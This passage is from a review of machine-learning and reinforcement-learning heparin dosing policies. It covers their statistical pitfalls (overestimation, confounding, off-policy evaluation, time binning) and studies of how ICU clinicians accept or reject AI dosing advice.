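Suppose two doses both have a true long-run value of 2, and individual results vary with a standard deviation of 6. If 200 patients received the first dose, the typical error in its estimated value is about 0.4. If three patients received the second, the typical error is about 3.5, so an estimate of 5 or more would occur by chance about one time in five. The software picks the dose with the highest estimate, so it tends to pick doses whose estimates are too high by chance. The update equation then carries the inflated estimate back to every earlier state that leads to this one.

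A neural network can only extrapolate the effect of a dose that nobody received, and the records contain no outcome to check the estimate against. Doctors almost never continue a full infusion in a patient with an aPTT of 150 seconds, so the records contain few examples of the harm this would do. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* describes a similar failure in sepsis, where a learned policy recommended less aggressive treatment for the sickest patients. In the records, these patients had received aggressive treatment and still had poor outcomes, and there were no untreated patients to show that the alternative was worse.

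### Keeping the policy close to what clinicians did

Lim, Park and Lee (2024), in *Development and Validation of Heparin Dosing Policies*, dealt with this by limiting the choice of doses, a method called a batch constraint. A second network learns how likely clinicians were to give each dose in a given state. The policy may consider a dose only if:

probability of that dose ÷ probability of the most common dose > 0.3

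Among the doses that pass, it picks the one with the highest long-run value. These invented probabilities show the effect in one state:

| Dose band | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' choices | 5% | 10% | 40% | 30% | 11% | 4% |
| Ratio to most common | 0.13 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.10 |

Only bands 2 and 3 meet the threshold. Lowering it to zero would remove the constraint, and raising it almost to one would leave a policy that copies the most common dose.

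The researchers used 1,911 admissions from MIMIC-III and the reward from 2016. On test patients, the estimated total reward was 3.48 for the constrained policy, between 0.12 and 1.58 for three unconstrained methods, and −2.47 for the clinicians. As a rough conversion, if every treatment lasted 36 hours and each hour scored plus or minus one, patients would be in range about 56% of the time under the constrained policy and 46% under the clinicians. This gain is an estimate and may not be real.

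The policy's state contains 16 measurements, including blood pressure, platelets and kidney function, but neither the aPTT nor the current heparin dose. This is a serious gap, because a nurse with a nomogram uses little else to set the dose. Lim and colleagues used the aPTT to calculate the reward but left it out of the state, which also weakens the constraint. Doctors often stop heparin when the aPTT is 150 seconds and seldom when it is 70. If the software cannot tell these patients apart, stopping may look rare for both, and the constraint could rule it out when it is needed. Other clotting tests in the state give only an indirect indication of the aPTT.

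Even with the constraint, the policy recommended high doses more often than the clinicians gave them, which Lim and colleagues call a more aggressive strategy. Each dose may be common for patients in that state, but a policy that repeatedly picks the highest dose allowed can produce a course of treatment that appears in none of the records. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* makes this criticism of methods that restrict individual actions without controlling the states those actions lead to.

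A ratio also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. A dose given to 40 of 100 similar patients has the same ratio as one given to two of five. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues therefore group similar states and treat an action as supported only if clinicians took it at least a set number of times in that group, with thresholds of 5, 10 and 15. The policy must choose unsupported actions as often as clinicians did and can choose freely only among the rest. In 78 children on ECMO, the constrained policy cut disagreement with clinicians by 71% compared with the unconstrained version. Its estimated value was somewhat lower, but still higher than that of simple imitation.

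The drawback of any such constraint is that the policy cannot move far from past practice. A constrained policy trained on records from before the 1993 nomogram trial would probably have excluded the larger starting dose that did better in that trial, because few doctors had used it. The same limit applies now to a patient who needs 30 units per kilogram per hour in a hospital where nearly everyone starts at 18. The policy can learn which of the usual doses suits each patient, and that may be useful, but finding out whether a rarely used dose is better requires a trial.

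### Inferring the goal from clinicians' doses

A policy can stay close to clinicians' aims as well as their doses. *OMG-RL* (Lim and Lee, 2024) used the same 1,911 admissions but inferred a reward from the doses clinicians chose. Lim and Lee argue that doctors consider much more than the aPTT, and that their aims can be inferred from their decisions. The inferred reward could reflect sensible caution toward patients likely to bleed, but it could equally reflect habits such as starting too low, because the method assumes that the recorded doses were reasonably good.

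Lim and Lee tested the policy in a simulator learned from the records. They counted a treatment as successful if aPTT stayed between roughly 62 and 98 seconds (a reward above 0.8) for at least two hours at some point in a 36-hour period. About 60% of simulated treatments succeeded, and a policy trained on the ordinary aPTT reward in the same simulator did about as well, so the inferred reward brought no clear gain on this measure. The measure is also easy to meet, because a patient could be out of range for the other 34 hours and still count as a success.

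Lim and Lee list several other heparin policies from 2020 to 2023. One group built a model that predicts a patient's next state and trained a policy on its predictions. The group later adapted a policy for typical patients to suit patients who respond unusually. Other groups used batch constraints or a related method that lowers the estimated value of doses unlike those in the records.

### Heparin in surgical sepsis

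In the most recent of these projects, Liu, Li and colleagues (*TECM*, December 2025) studied heparin in patients who developed sepsis around the time of surgery. Their aim differed from that of the other projects. They sought to reduce organ failure and death, and did not include the aPTT in the state or reward. Whether heparin helps such patients is disputed. The paper cites some studies in which it seemed to lower mortality and others that found no significant effect.

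The reward is the improvement in an organ failure score from one four-hour period to the next, with a penalty of 15 points for death. The usual version of the score changes in steps, so platelet counts of 102 and 149 get the same score, while a count of 99 is one point worse. This reward uses smooth curves instead, a change that would also improve the 2016 heparin reward. But it has no term for bleeding or clotting. Platelet counts and blood pressure may reflect a major bleed, though a policy could still gain points while causing smaller ones.

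The doses are also far below those used to treat clots. The policy chooses between no heparin and four dose bands, and the highest band covers everything above 3.5 units per kilogram per hour. For an 80-kilogram patient, a recommendation of the highest band could mean 300 units an hour or the full treatment rate of 1,440, so a clinician could not program a pump from it.

The paper reports that its best policy reduced mortality from 1.83% to 0.74% and the average hospital stay from 11.1 to 9.4 days. No patient was treated using the policy. The lower figures come from past cases in which doctors' doses matched the policy's most of the time, and those patients may have been less ill. The 1.83% is also puzzling because the paper gives 90-day mortality of 22.5% for patients in one database and 14.7% in the other. Some of the gap may arise because the researchers split very long records into segments,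 so a patient who died could also contribute segments that ended in survival. If so, 1.83% is the share of segments that ended in death, and neither percentage is a patient's risk of dying.

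## What retrospective tests of a dosing algorithm can show

Claims that a learned heparin policy would do better than clinicians rest on past patient records, which don't show what would have happened if the doctor had given a different dose. A model can therefore predict the recorded outcomes well and still recommend harmful doses.

### Why more heparin can seem to lower the aPTT

Doctors consider how a patient is likely to respond when they choose a treatment, as *Learning Counterfactual Representations for Estimating Individual Dose-Response Curves* (2019) points out. With heparin, patients who respond poorly get higher infusion rates, and many of them still have a low aPTT. This is confounding by indication, in which the reason for choosing a dose also affects the result.

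These six invented patients illustrate the problem:

| Patient | Response to heparin | Infusion rate | aPTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ordinary | 1,000 units/h | 70 s |
| B | ordinary | 1,200 units/h | 78 s |
| C | ordinary | 1,400 units/h | 86 s |
| D | resistant | 1,800 units/h | 48 s |
| E | resistant | 2,000 units/h | 50 s |
| F | resistant | 2,200 units/h | 52 s |

Heparin raises the aPTT in all six patients. An extra 200 units an hour adds 8 seconds in the ordinary patients and 2 seconds in the resistant ones. But a straight line fitted to the whole table slopes the wrong way, with the aPTT falling by about 5 seconds for every extra 200 units an hour.

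The line's predictions are off by 8 seconds on average, compared with 14 seconds for a model that predicts the average aPTT for every patient. The line is useful for forecasting because, in these records, a high infusion rate is a sign of a resistant patient. Using it to choose a dose is harmful. To raise patient E's aPTT from 50 to 80 seconds, the software would cut the infusion from 2,000 to about 1,000 units an hour, and the aPTT would instead fall to 40 seconds.

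A model that also had each patient's earlier doses and results could detect much of the resistance. Other reasons for a dose are harder to detect. A doctor may keep the rate low because a wound is oozing, and never record that in a form software can use. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) stresses that no statistical test can confirm that a dataset contains every such factor, so researchers have to ask clinicians what guides their decisions. Hospital protocols also shape doses, and *Analysis of aPTT predictors after unfractionated heparin administration in intensive care units* acknowledges that its models did not account for the differences between six hospitals' protocols.

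Belogolovsky, Greenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Individualized Dosing Dynamics via Neural Eigen Decomposition*, tested how well models predict when dosing habits change. They trained models on simulated data in which the dose went down as the measured signal went up, then tested them with that rule reversed. In one setting, the mean squared error of a standard recurrent network rose from 0.38 to 2.35, while that of their own model, which handles doses separately from measurements, rose from 0.22 to 0.33.

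The model also gave the best aPTT forecasts on 5,866 heparin treatments from MIMIC. But the test patients came from the same hospital as the training patients, so this part of the study did not check whether the forecasts would stay accurate when real patients were dosed under a new rule.

### Off-policy evaluation

To estimate how a new policy would perform, researchers can give extra weight to past patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy would have done. This method is called importance weighting, or importance sampling:

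estimated value = (1 ÷ number of patients) × sum of (weight × total reward) over all patients

weight = product, over all decisions, of (policy's probability of the dose given ÷ clinicians' probability of that dose)

If the policy recommends exactly one dose at each decision, that dose has probability 1 and every other dose has probability 0. A patient's weight is then zero if even one dose they received differs from the recommended dose.

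Suppose a policy makes a decision every four hours, or 12 decisions in 48 hours, and clinicians chose the same dose as the policy half the time. The chance that a patient's treatment matches the policy throughout is 0.5¹², or one in 4,096. Each matching patient has a weight of 4,096, so in a study of 4,096 patients the estimate would typically depend on one person. The policy's estimated value would be 12 if that person was in range at every step, scoring 12 points, and −12 if they were out of range throughout.

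The share of usable patients depends heavily on how often clinicians agree with the policy and how many decisions there are:

| Agreement at each decision | Match on all 12 (every 4 hours) | Match on all 48 (every hour) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 4,096 | 1 in 280 trillion |
| 80% | 1 in 15 | 1 in 45,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 3.5 | 1 in 157 |

These figures apply only if agreement at one decision is independent of agreement at the next. In real records, patients whose treatment matches the policy's choices also tend to be unusual. Gottesman and colleagues evaluated a sepsis policy on 3,855 test patients from MIMIC, and on average only 25 had a weight above zero. Those patients stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

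Researchers can make the estimate more stable, but this introduces some bias. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* describes rescaling the weights, and "doubly robust" methods that combine them with a model of the expected reward. Both can still give misleading results. With rescaled weights, a policy of never treating sepsis seemed to beat all the others Gottesman and colleagues tried, because the only patients whose care matched it had not needed treatment. A purely model-based estimate gave the learned policy a score of about 70, although a cohort with no deaths would have scored about 50.

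Heparin policies are somewhat easier to evaluate than sepsis policies because aPTT results arrive during treatment, whereas survival is known only at the end. Researchers can therefore weight each reward using only the doses given up to that point. If each recorded dose has a 50% chance of matching the policy's, one patient in 16 still matches after four decisions and one in 64 after six, so old records are a better guide to a policy's first few doses than to its second day.

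All these weights also depend on an estimate of how likely clinicians were to give each dose, and that estimate is wrong if clinicians acted on information missing from the records. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) shows that even a small amount of hidden information at every decision can badly bias the result. For example, if each estimated probability is off by 10% in the same direction, the weight after 12 decisions is off by a factor of about three.

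A partial remedy is to calculate a range instead of a single value. The researcher uses judgment to set a limit on how strongly hidden factors could have influenced treatment and outcome, then calculates the best and worst results consistent with that limit. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises against trusting the evaluation if the range is wide, unless researchers collect the missing data.

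### Did patients do better when their doses matched?

A simpler argument for an algorithm is that patients did best when their doctors' doses were close to its recommendations, but the same pattern can appear for policies that ignore the patient's condition. Gottesman and colleagues found this in sepsis. They plotted mortality against the gap between the dose given and the dose their learned policy recommended, and mortality was lowest where the gap was zero. The pattern was the same for a policy that chose treatments at random and for one that never treated anybody. For drugs that raise blood pressure, the three curves were indistinguishable.

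The pattern arose because sicker patients received larger doses and died more often. Most recommended doses were small compared with the largest doses given, so the patients with a large gap between the two were mainly those who had received a lot of treatment.

The same thing can happen with heparin. Imagine a policy that always recommends 18 units per kilogram per hour and ignores every blood test. Of 100 invented patients, 60 respond normally and stay near that rate, and 5% of them have a bleed or clot. The other 40 are sicker and need repeated dose changes, and 20% of them have a bleed or clot. Patients whose doses matched the policy had bleeds or clots at a quarter of the rate of those whose doses didn't, yet keeping the other 40 on the standard dose could have made them worse.

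Lin and colleagues acknowledge that patients whose doses matched their heparin policy might simply have been healthier, so they adjusted for a few measures of illness. Another weakness is that their measure of agreement averages the gap between recommended and given doses over the whole treatment. A patient who received far more than recommended on the first day and far less on the second could therefore count as a perfect match.

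Liu and colleagues counted a patient as matching their surgical sepsis policy if the doctors' doses agreed with it for more than 70% of the recorded period. They compared deaths and length of stay using a simple statistical test and reported no adjustment for severity. Short records are also easier to match by chance. If each decision has a 50% chance of agreeing with the policy, a record with one decision matches half the time, while a record with 12 decisions matches about 7% of the time. This could partly explain why matching patients had shorter hospital stays.

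### Records forced into regular time steps

Staff draw blood and adjust pumps at irregular times, but most learning methods expect evenly spaced steps. Researchers therefore usually sort the records into fixed periods and average the values in each one, a process called temporal resampling or binning. If a nurse stops heparin for the first hour of a four-hour period and then runs it at 1,200 units an hour, the average is 900 units an hour, a rate the patient never received, and the pause no longer appears in the data.

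Resampling can also make cause and effect appear reversed. To keep later measurements from influencing a decision, researchers often pair each dose with measurements from the previous period. If a high aPTT and the dose cut that followed it fall in the same period, the high result will seem to come after the cut. A policy could then wrongly learn that less heparin raises the aPTT.

Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, looked for such reversals in the records of 12,238 intensive care patients on insulin infusions. Staff typically raised the insulin rate 14 minutes after a high glucose reading. Sorting the records into periods of one to four hours reversed the apparent order of more than 70% of these pairs of measurement and adjustment.

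They then ran a simulated trial, published in February 2026, with 30 virtual patients who had type 1 diabetes. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts the simulator they used as a substitute for animal studies. A competent but imperfect simulated clinician adjusted insulin at random intervals of 10 minutes to two hours. The researchers trained three learning methods on the resulting records, both with the original timing and resampled to intervals of 10 minutes, two hours and four hours. Finally, they tested the learned policies on virtual patients not used in training.

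One of the three methods only imitated the clinician. The other two tried to improve on the clinician, and succeeded when they learned from the original timing. Every policy trained on four-hour periods did worse than the clinician, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original records. Off-policy evaluation did not reveal this problem. Its predictions were reasonably accurate on the original records, but on data sorted into two- or four-hour periods it predicted scores 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved.

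Frost and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation may exaggerate the damage. Its patients were simpler than real ones, and its decision times were random, whereas real staff act sooner when a patient gets worse. Nobody has repeated the experiment for heparin, where blood results are much less frequent. The warning is still relevant because *Development and Validation of Heparin Dosing Policies* used hourly averages and Liu and colleagues used four-hour periods.

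Boie and colleagues used two-hour periods in their aPTT model and warned that these might hide significant changes, although one-hour and four-hour periods gave similar accuracy. This gives some reassurance about forecasts made when doctors chose the doses, but little about a policy that chooses new doses.

### The case for using old records

Despite these problems, ignoring the records would be wasteful. Gottesman and colleagues compare it to telling a clinician to learn only from personal experience and never from colleagues. A retrospective test costs little and exposes no patient to a bad dose. Lin and colleagues note that trials are expensive, produce less data and often must exclude the patients at highest risk, who do appear in hospital records.

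Records are also more useful for rejecting a bad policy than for proving a good one, because one serious fault is enough to reject a policy. Developers can check what a heparin policy recommends when the aPTT is 150 seconds or the platelet count has halved. If it recommends continuing the full infusion, they can reject it without estimating any outcomes.

Retrospective tests can also show whether an algorithm's recommendations are stable. Gottesman and colleagues sorted sepsis patients into 100 groups with similar measurements and learned a policy from the groups. When they repeated the sorting from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the first on only about 26% of treatment choices. A heparin policy that changed this much between training runs would not be ready for patients, even if its estimated value were high.

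In another of their tests, a policy that could decide only when to put patients on a ventilator recommended ventilation much more often than doctors did. It had learned to recognize patients who needed more care, and ventilation was the only treatment it could recommend. The excess disappeared when the researchers added fluids and blood pressure drugs to its choices. A policy that can only change the heparin rate could make a similar mistake with a patient who needs a transfusion or a different anticoagulant.

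### Stronger retrospective tests

Researchers can plan an analysis of old records as if it were a randomized trial, an approach called target trial emulation. They write down who would enter the trial, which dosing rules it would compare, when follow-up would start and which outcomes it would measure, then look for records that fit. For heparin, they might enter each patient at the first aPTT below 60 seconds and compare raising the infusion rate by 2 units per kilogram per hour with raising it by 4. They would adjust only for what staff knew at that moment, and count bleeds and clots over the next three days.

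This discipline prevents several of the mistakes described so far, such as selecting patients whose infusions turned out to last more than 48 hours, as Abdel-Hafez and colleagues did, or defining a treatment group by how closely the whole course later matched a policy. However, researchers still cannot adjust for a reason that nobody recorded.

Simulators let researchers try doses that doctors never gave, but they contain only the effects that their designers added or that appeared in the records. He and Mintz built their heparin simulation from the same 25 patients they had used to test their model's predictions. All 25 had at least 20 recorded heparin doses, so the simulation left out anyone who stopped treatment early. A fairer test would use a simulator that another team built from other patients and that included contaminated samples, delayed results and sudden bleeding.

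Clinicians can also review the recommendations directly. One of the more thorough examples is *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (Desman, Hong and colleagues, 2025), which presents an insulin model for the first day after heart surgery. The researchers trained the model on data from 5,228 patients in MIMIC and tested it on 920 others, then on 649 from a database covering many American hospitals.

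In off-policy evaluation, the model's estimated score was higher than the clinicians' in both tests. In the MIMIC test patients, the model scored 0.0 and the clinicians −1.29. In the outside patients, the scores were −0.63 and −1.02, respectively. The model's advantage shrank from 1.29 to 0.39, perhaps partly because the researchers had trained 200 models and picked the one that scored best on the MIMIC test patients. They also had to exclude 4,838 outside patients whose drug records were unclear, more than seven times as many as they kept. They sorted the data into one-hour periods, so the problems that Frost and colleagues found may apply.

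The expert review covered 20 patients and had three phases:

- Two endocrinologists chose the hourly doses they considered best, after seeing the whole record, including later glucose results. The model's doses differed from theirs by an average of 0.9 units in the MIMIC patients, compared with 1.97 for the doses actually given. In the outside patients, the figures were 1.90 and 2.24.
- Six other clinicians then dosed the same patients, also with hindsight. The model came about as close to the endocrinologists' doses as they did, with no statistically significant differences.
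- Two further intensive care specialists rated all the dosing plans without knowing which came from the model. They rated its safety, effectiveness and acceptability as equal to or better than the clinicians'.

This is much better evidence than matching alone, because the experts judged the model's recommendations themselves, and blinding the ratings makes bias for or against software less likely. But no patient received the doses they judged. Twenty patients are also too few to reveal uncommon errors. If the model made no dangerous recommendation for any of them, it could still make one for up to 14% of patients. Desman and colleagues call for a silent deployment, followed by a clinical trial.

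A similar review of heparin doses would be harder to interpret because experts would have far fewer blood results for judging the effect of each dose.

### What requires live patients

Few policies are tested in people. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies of offline reinforcement learning from 2016 to 2026. Of these, 45 used only existing records, two used a simulator, and three ran a prospective trial in people.

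A silent trial shows whether the software works with data as they arrive. A laboratory result may be late, the patient's weight may be missing, and the recorded infusion rate may lag behind the pump. Developers can count how often the software fails to produce a dose or produces one very different from the doctor's. They can also ask doctors about those disagreements the same day, while they still remember details missing from the record, such as an oozing wound. But because patients still receive the doctors' doses, a silent trial cannot show how the software's doses would have affected them.

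In a randomized trial, chance decides who receives the software's doses, so differences in severity even out on average between the groups, including differences that nobody recorded. The trial also supplies far more direct evidence about a new policy. If 200 patients were assigned to the 12-decision policy and staff followed its advice, researchers would observe 200 complete treatments under it. They would need the records of about 820,000 past patients to find that many, if clinicians had agreed with the policy half the time on each decision.

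## How clinicians respond to dosing advice from software

Decision support affects a patient's dose, for better or worse, only if a clinician acts on it. No published study appears to have measured how clinicians respond when a machine-learning model recommends a heparin dose, so the evidence comes from simpler heparin tools and from software for other treatments.

### Simpler heparin tools

Clinicians' stated opinions of a dosing tool, including their reasons for avoiding it, can be a poor guide to whether they use it. At the New England hospital where doctors used a computerized nomogram for only 9% of heparin patients, 13 of 36 residents surveyed (36%) said they preferred the nomogram. Yet only 29 of 138 doctors ordered it even once, and none used it every time. Balcezak and colleagues had designed the ordering screen to make both methods equally easy. Five residents said they didn't use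 the nomogram because they had trouble getting weights, although the screen displayed the patient's weight and calculated the dose.

During heart ablation, by contrast, staff followed nearly all the bolus recommendations from the program Digital Intern. Kalscheur and colleagues report that seven nurses gave it an average of 96 out of 100 on a standard ease-of-use questionnaire, on which 68 is average.

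Another module of Digital Intern calculates how many units of red cells a patient needs, and clinicians often reject its advice. Choudhury, Asan and Medow (2022), in *Clinicians' Perceptions of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Blood Utilization Calculator*, interviewed ten regular users. They typically trusted the calculator when it agreed with them or when the patient was a standard case, and otherwise often bypassed it. Some had tried it on patients outside its scope, such as people with sickle cell disease, and thought less of it afterward. Ablation nurses likely respond differently in part because they see the effect of a dose within minutes, so they quickly learn whether the advice works. Staff managing an ordinary heparin infusion have far fewer chances to learn this.

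### Vancomycin advice at the Mayo Clinic

The closest study of dosing advice in intensive care concerns vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high levels and fail to control an infection at low ones. Liu, Barreto and colleagues (2023), in *Discrepancy between perceptions and acceptance of clinical decision support Systems*, interviewed 13 pharmacists who dosed critically ill patients at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. Each pharmacist chose a dose for eight cases based on real patients, then saw the dose an AI tool recommended, for a total of 104 case discussions.

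Most of the pharmacists welcomed the tool. Nine of the 13 agreed that it could improve their dosing decisions, though nine were neutral on whether they would perform better if they used it routinely. In the cases themselves, the pharmacist's dose differed from the tool's in 88 of 104 discussions (48 higher and 40 lower). In 69 of those 88, the pharmacist declined to change it. They gave several reasons:

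- They distrusted the tool or were confident in their own choice. One said, "I like my dosing better."
- They could not see why it recommended that dose.
- It gave a dose for a single moment, whereas they planned to start high and adjust as the kidneys and blood pressure responded.
- It did not analyze the case in enough depth, for example by considering that an infected knee joint needs a higher level of the drug.
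- It could not combine the laboratory results with the patient's overall condition.
- It did not show how likely their own dose was to be too high or too low.

Pharmacists were willing to change in 19 cases, mainly because the two doses were already close. The tool therefore had the least influence when the doses differed most, which is when its advice could do the most good or harm.

The study did not establish which dose was better, so the 69 refusals were not necessarily mistakes. The researchers had told the pharmacists that the tool performed very well overall, but not what information it used. The refusals may also have had little to do with software. Eight of the 13 pharmacists said they change 70% to 80% of the vancomycin doses that doctors enter, so they routinely reject other people's doses.

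### Trust and the sickest patients

Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Acute Care*, surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, about two-thirds of them from intensive care. For a stable ward patient, 75% said they would trust AI recommendations. The share fell to 47% for a ward patient who was getting worse and 44% for a critically ill one.

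These answers were about imagined situations, and only 22 respondents had used AI in their clinical work. When the researchers took five doctors and advanced practitioners through a sepsis case, the pattern partly reversed. The five were skeptical of AI for routine first steps, such as the initial fluids, and more open to it for harder decisions later. Five people are too few to overturn the survey, but clinicians may answer differently about a kind of patient than about a particular decision. The difference could matter for heparin infusions in intensive care, where the patient is very sick but the calculation is fairly routine.

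### What intensive care doctors did with AI advice

Three experiments, none involving real patients, measured how AI advice changed doctors' choices about fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for sepsis.

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues gave 86 intensive care doctors 16 written cases each. When doctors saw an AI dose, their fluid prescriptions differed by an average of 90 milliliters an hour from those that other doctors wrote for the same patients without advice. Doctors' attitudes to AI did not predict how closely they followed its advice. Afterward, seniors rated their likelihood of using such a system at 2.2 out of 5 and trainees at 2.6, so doctors who say they are unlikely to use a program may still be influenced by its advice.

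Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin and a researcher playing the nurse, in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. Each doctor assessed six patients, prescribed doses, saw an invented AI recommendation and prescribed again. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe, for example a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaky heart valves and raised blood pressure.

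Doctors changed their prescriptions in 46% of the trials. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones if a machine were about to carry them out. The 92% of clinicians counted as rejecting unsafe advice in the paper's abstract include doctors who only asked for a second opinion.

Festor and colleagues also calculated how far each doctor moved toward the advice:

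influence = (final dose − first dose) ÷ (advised dose − first dose)

If a doctor first chooses 1,600 units of heparin an hour, sees advice of 2,160 and settles on 1,880, the advice has an influence of 0.5, because the doctor moved half of the way towards it. Safe and unsafe advice did not differ significantly in influence. This is worrying because unsafe doses tend to be further from the doctor's first choice, so moving the same fraction of the way towards them changes the dose more.

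The most recent experiment, from October 2026, also measured the quality of the decisions. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 US critical care physicians to treat up to six deliberately difficult written cases. Five specialists had already rated every possible treatment, and a choice counted as optimal if they had given it their top rating. Each physician received one of three kinds of advice and treated one case without any.

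| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal if physicians had always followed it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The difference between 56.3% and 47.1% was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not prove that advice improved decisions, but the physicians did much better than the recommendations they saw. When the advice was poor, many picked a treatment one step away from it, and those choices were optimal far more often than choices further away. HospiMedica's *AI-Based System to Recommend Clinical Treatments for Sepsis Patients in ICU* summarizes an earlier study of 24 clinicians, most of whom also accepted parts of the AI's advice and rejected others.

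The same model had looked better than clinicians in an off-policy evaluation on 6,928 past patients, though its advantage disappeared in some groups of complex cases. Neither result would have predicted how well physicians performed when given its advice.

Adjusting the recommended dose works when it is somewhat wrong. If the patient needs more heparin and the only question is how much, a rate halfway between the clinician's and the program's is a sensible compromise. That compromise is still dangerous if the patient has heparin-induced thrombocytopenia and should receive no heparin.

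### Missing bedside information

Clinicians often object that software cannot see the patient. The objection is sound, since the heparin programs described so far cannot account for an oozing wound unless someone records it. But some of the information the Mayo pharmacists wanted, such as trends in urine output and blood pressure, is already in the electronic record, and developers could add it to the programs.

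The extra information can protect patients only if clinicians use it. In the simulated ward, doctors looked at the AI screen more after unsafe advice than after safe advice, but they did not look significantly more at the chart, monitor or patient. This strengthens the case for the prompts suggested earlier, such as a reminder to check the platelet count before a large change in heparin.

### Opaque reasoning and the value of explanations

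At Emory, 79% of respondents said that understanding an AI's output increases their trust. More trust is useful only if clinicians can tell good advice from bad, and the experiments provide little evidence that explanations help them do this.

In the experiment with 86 doctors, each doctor saw some of the AI doses with a list of the patient measurements that had most influenced the dose. With this explanation, fluid prescriptions shifted by 85 milliliters an hour, about the same as without it. Doctors who called the explanations useful did not follow the advice more closely. The study measured only how much doses changed, so it cannot show whether the explanations improved them.

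*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analyzed where 19 of the doctors in the simulated ward looked. Each explanation drew an average of 94 glances when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, a difference that could be due to chance. With so few doctors, the study could easily have missed a real effect. Every doctor saw four explanations at once, so there was also no comparison with advice given without an explanation.

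Research on other medical tasks is mixed. The 2023 paper by Nagendran and colleagues cites a chest X-ray study in which explanations improved accuracy among doctors who were not specialists in the task, but not among specialists. The specialists felt more confident when they thought advice came from an AI, but they were no more accurate. The paper also cites a non-medical experiment in which explanations made people follow advice more, whether the explanations were good or poor.

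A heparin program might do better to show values that a clinician can check and dispute, such as "baseline aPTT 30 seconds, estimated clearance twice the average." A ranking of the measurements that most influenced the recommended dose does not show whether the dose is right.

### No stated uncertainty

One Mayo pharmacist would have reconsidered a dose if the tool had given a 70% probability that it was too high, while another would have needed 95%. In the experiment with 86 doctors, the AI also gave doses without a range.

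This is a reasonable complaint about heparin software. By the earlier calculation, when the Queensland model forecasts 85 seconds, the result has a roughly even chance of falling between 60 and 100. A doctor who sees only "85 seconds" will probably expect better odds. Developers can fairly easily add a range and the odds that the result will fall within it, but they would have to check at each hospital that those odds are accurate.

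More information can also hinder clinicians. In the experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, physicians who saw several options did no better than without advice, and one complained of "opposing recommendations with similar confidence." One dose with a plain range is probably easier to use than several doses.

### Fear of over-reliance

Four-fifths of the Emory respondents agreed that over-reliance on AI puts patients at risk, and the experiments partly support this view. Doctors in the simulated ward would have let 17% of unsafe recommendations go ahead. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose it in 27% of cases, compared with 8% without advice, and the increase was not clearly larger when the advice was good. Physicians who saw a list of treatments to avoid tended to avoid them even when one was a good treatment.

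The 83% success rate in the simulated ward may be too optimistic for heparin, because the unsafe doses there were extreme and the doctors had committed to their own dose before they saw the advice. If leftover apixaban raises the anti-Xa result, a program might recommend a rate that is too low but looks ordinary, and few people would stop it. Asking clinicians to choose a dose first might help, but it would take up much of the time the software is meant to save.

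### The cost of rejecting good advice

Doctors in the simulated ward also stopped 29% of safe recommendations. If a program made 1,000 recommendations and ten were unsafe, doctors would stop about eight of the unsafe ones and 287 of the safe ones at the rates in that experiment. Some refusals of safe recommendations would do no harm, because the doctor's own dose would be just as good. But if the program is better on average, many patients would be worse off because of these refusals.

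In 2006, *A survey of factors affecting clinician acceptance of clinical decision support* cited reports that clinicians overrode 54% to 91% of computer suggestions, although almost all the alerts they overrode were correct. In the heparin study by Balcezak and colleagues, 69% of patients dosed by nomogram reached the therapeutic range within 48 hours, compared with 52% of the others. If the nomogram caused the whole difference, using it for the other 680 patients would have brought roughly 115 more into range in that time.

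Nurses who use insulin software in intensive care seldom reject its advice. *Software-guided versus nurse-directed blood glucose control in critically ill patients* describes a trial in which 777 patients received software-guided insulin. Staff made 147 major changes to the advice, affecting 0.7% of glucose measurements, and only 14 were classed as justified. So clinicians' extra knowledge of the patient does not guarantee that their overrides are right.

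Nurses may follow dosing software even when they have a low opinion of it. *Glucose control in intensive care* reports that nurses in Graz and Zurich followed 98.2% of an insulin program's dose advice, with no significant difference between the two units. In a questionnaire, 31 of 33 nurses in Graz rated the program's efficacy favorably, but only two of 18 in Zurich did. Only 28% of the Zurich nurses replied, so those who disliked the program may have been more likely to answer. Still, acceptance may have been high only because following the program was part of the nurses' job.

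Clinicians also apply a looser standard to nomograms than to software. At the hospital in Newark, 40% of test results were in range on the second day of protocol dosing, and a program with that record would struggle to win approval. The difference is partly justified because staff can check a table in seconds and know its weaknesses, and no trial has shown that a machine-learning model does better. But a fair evaluation would compare a new program with the nomogram it would replace, including the patients whom the nomogram leaves out of range.

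### Better evidence and responsibility for errors

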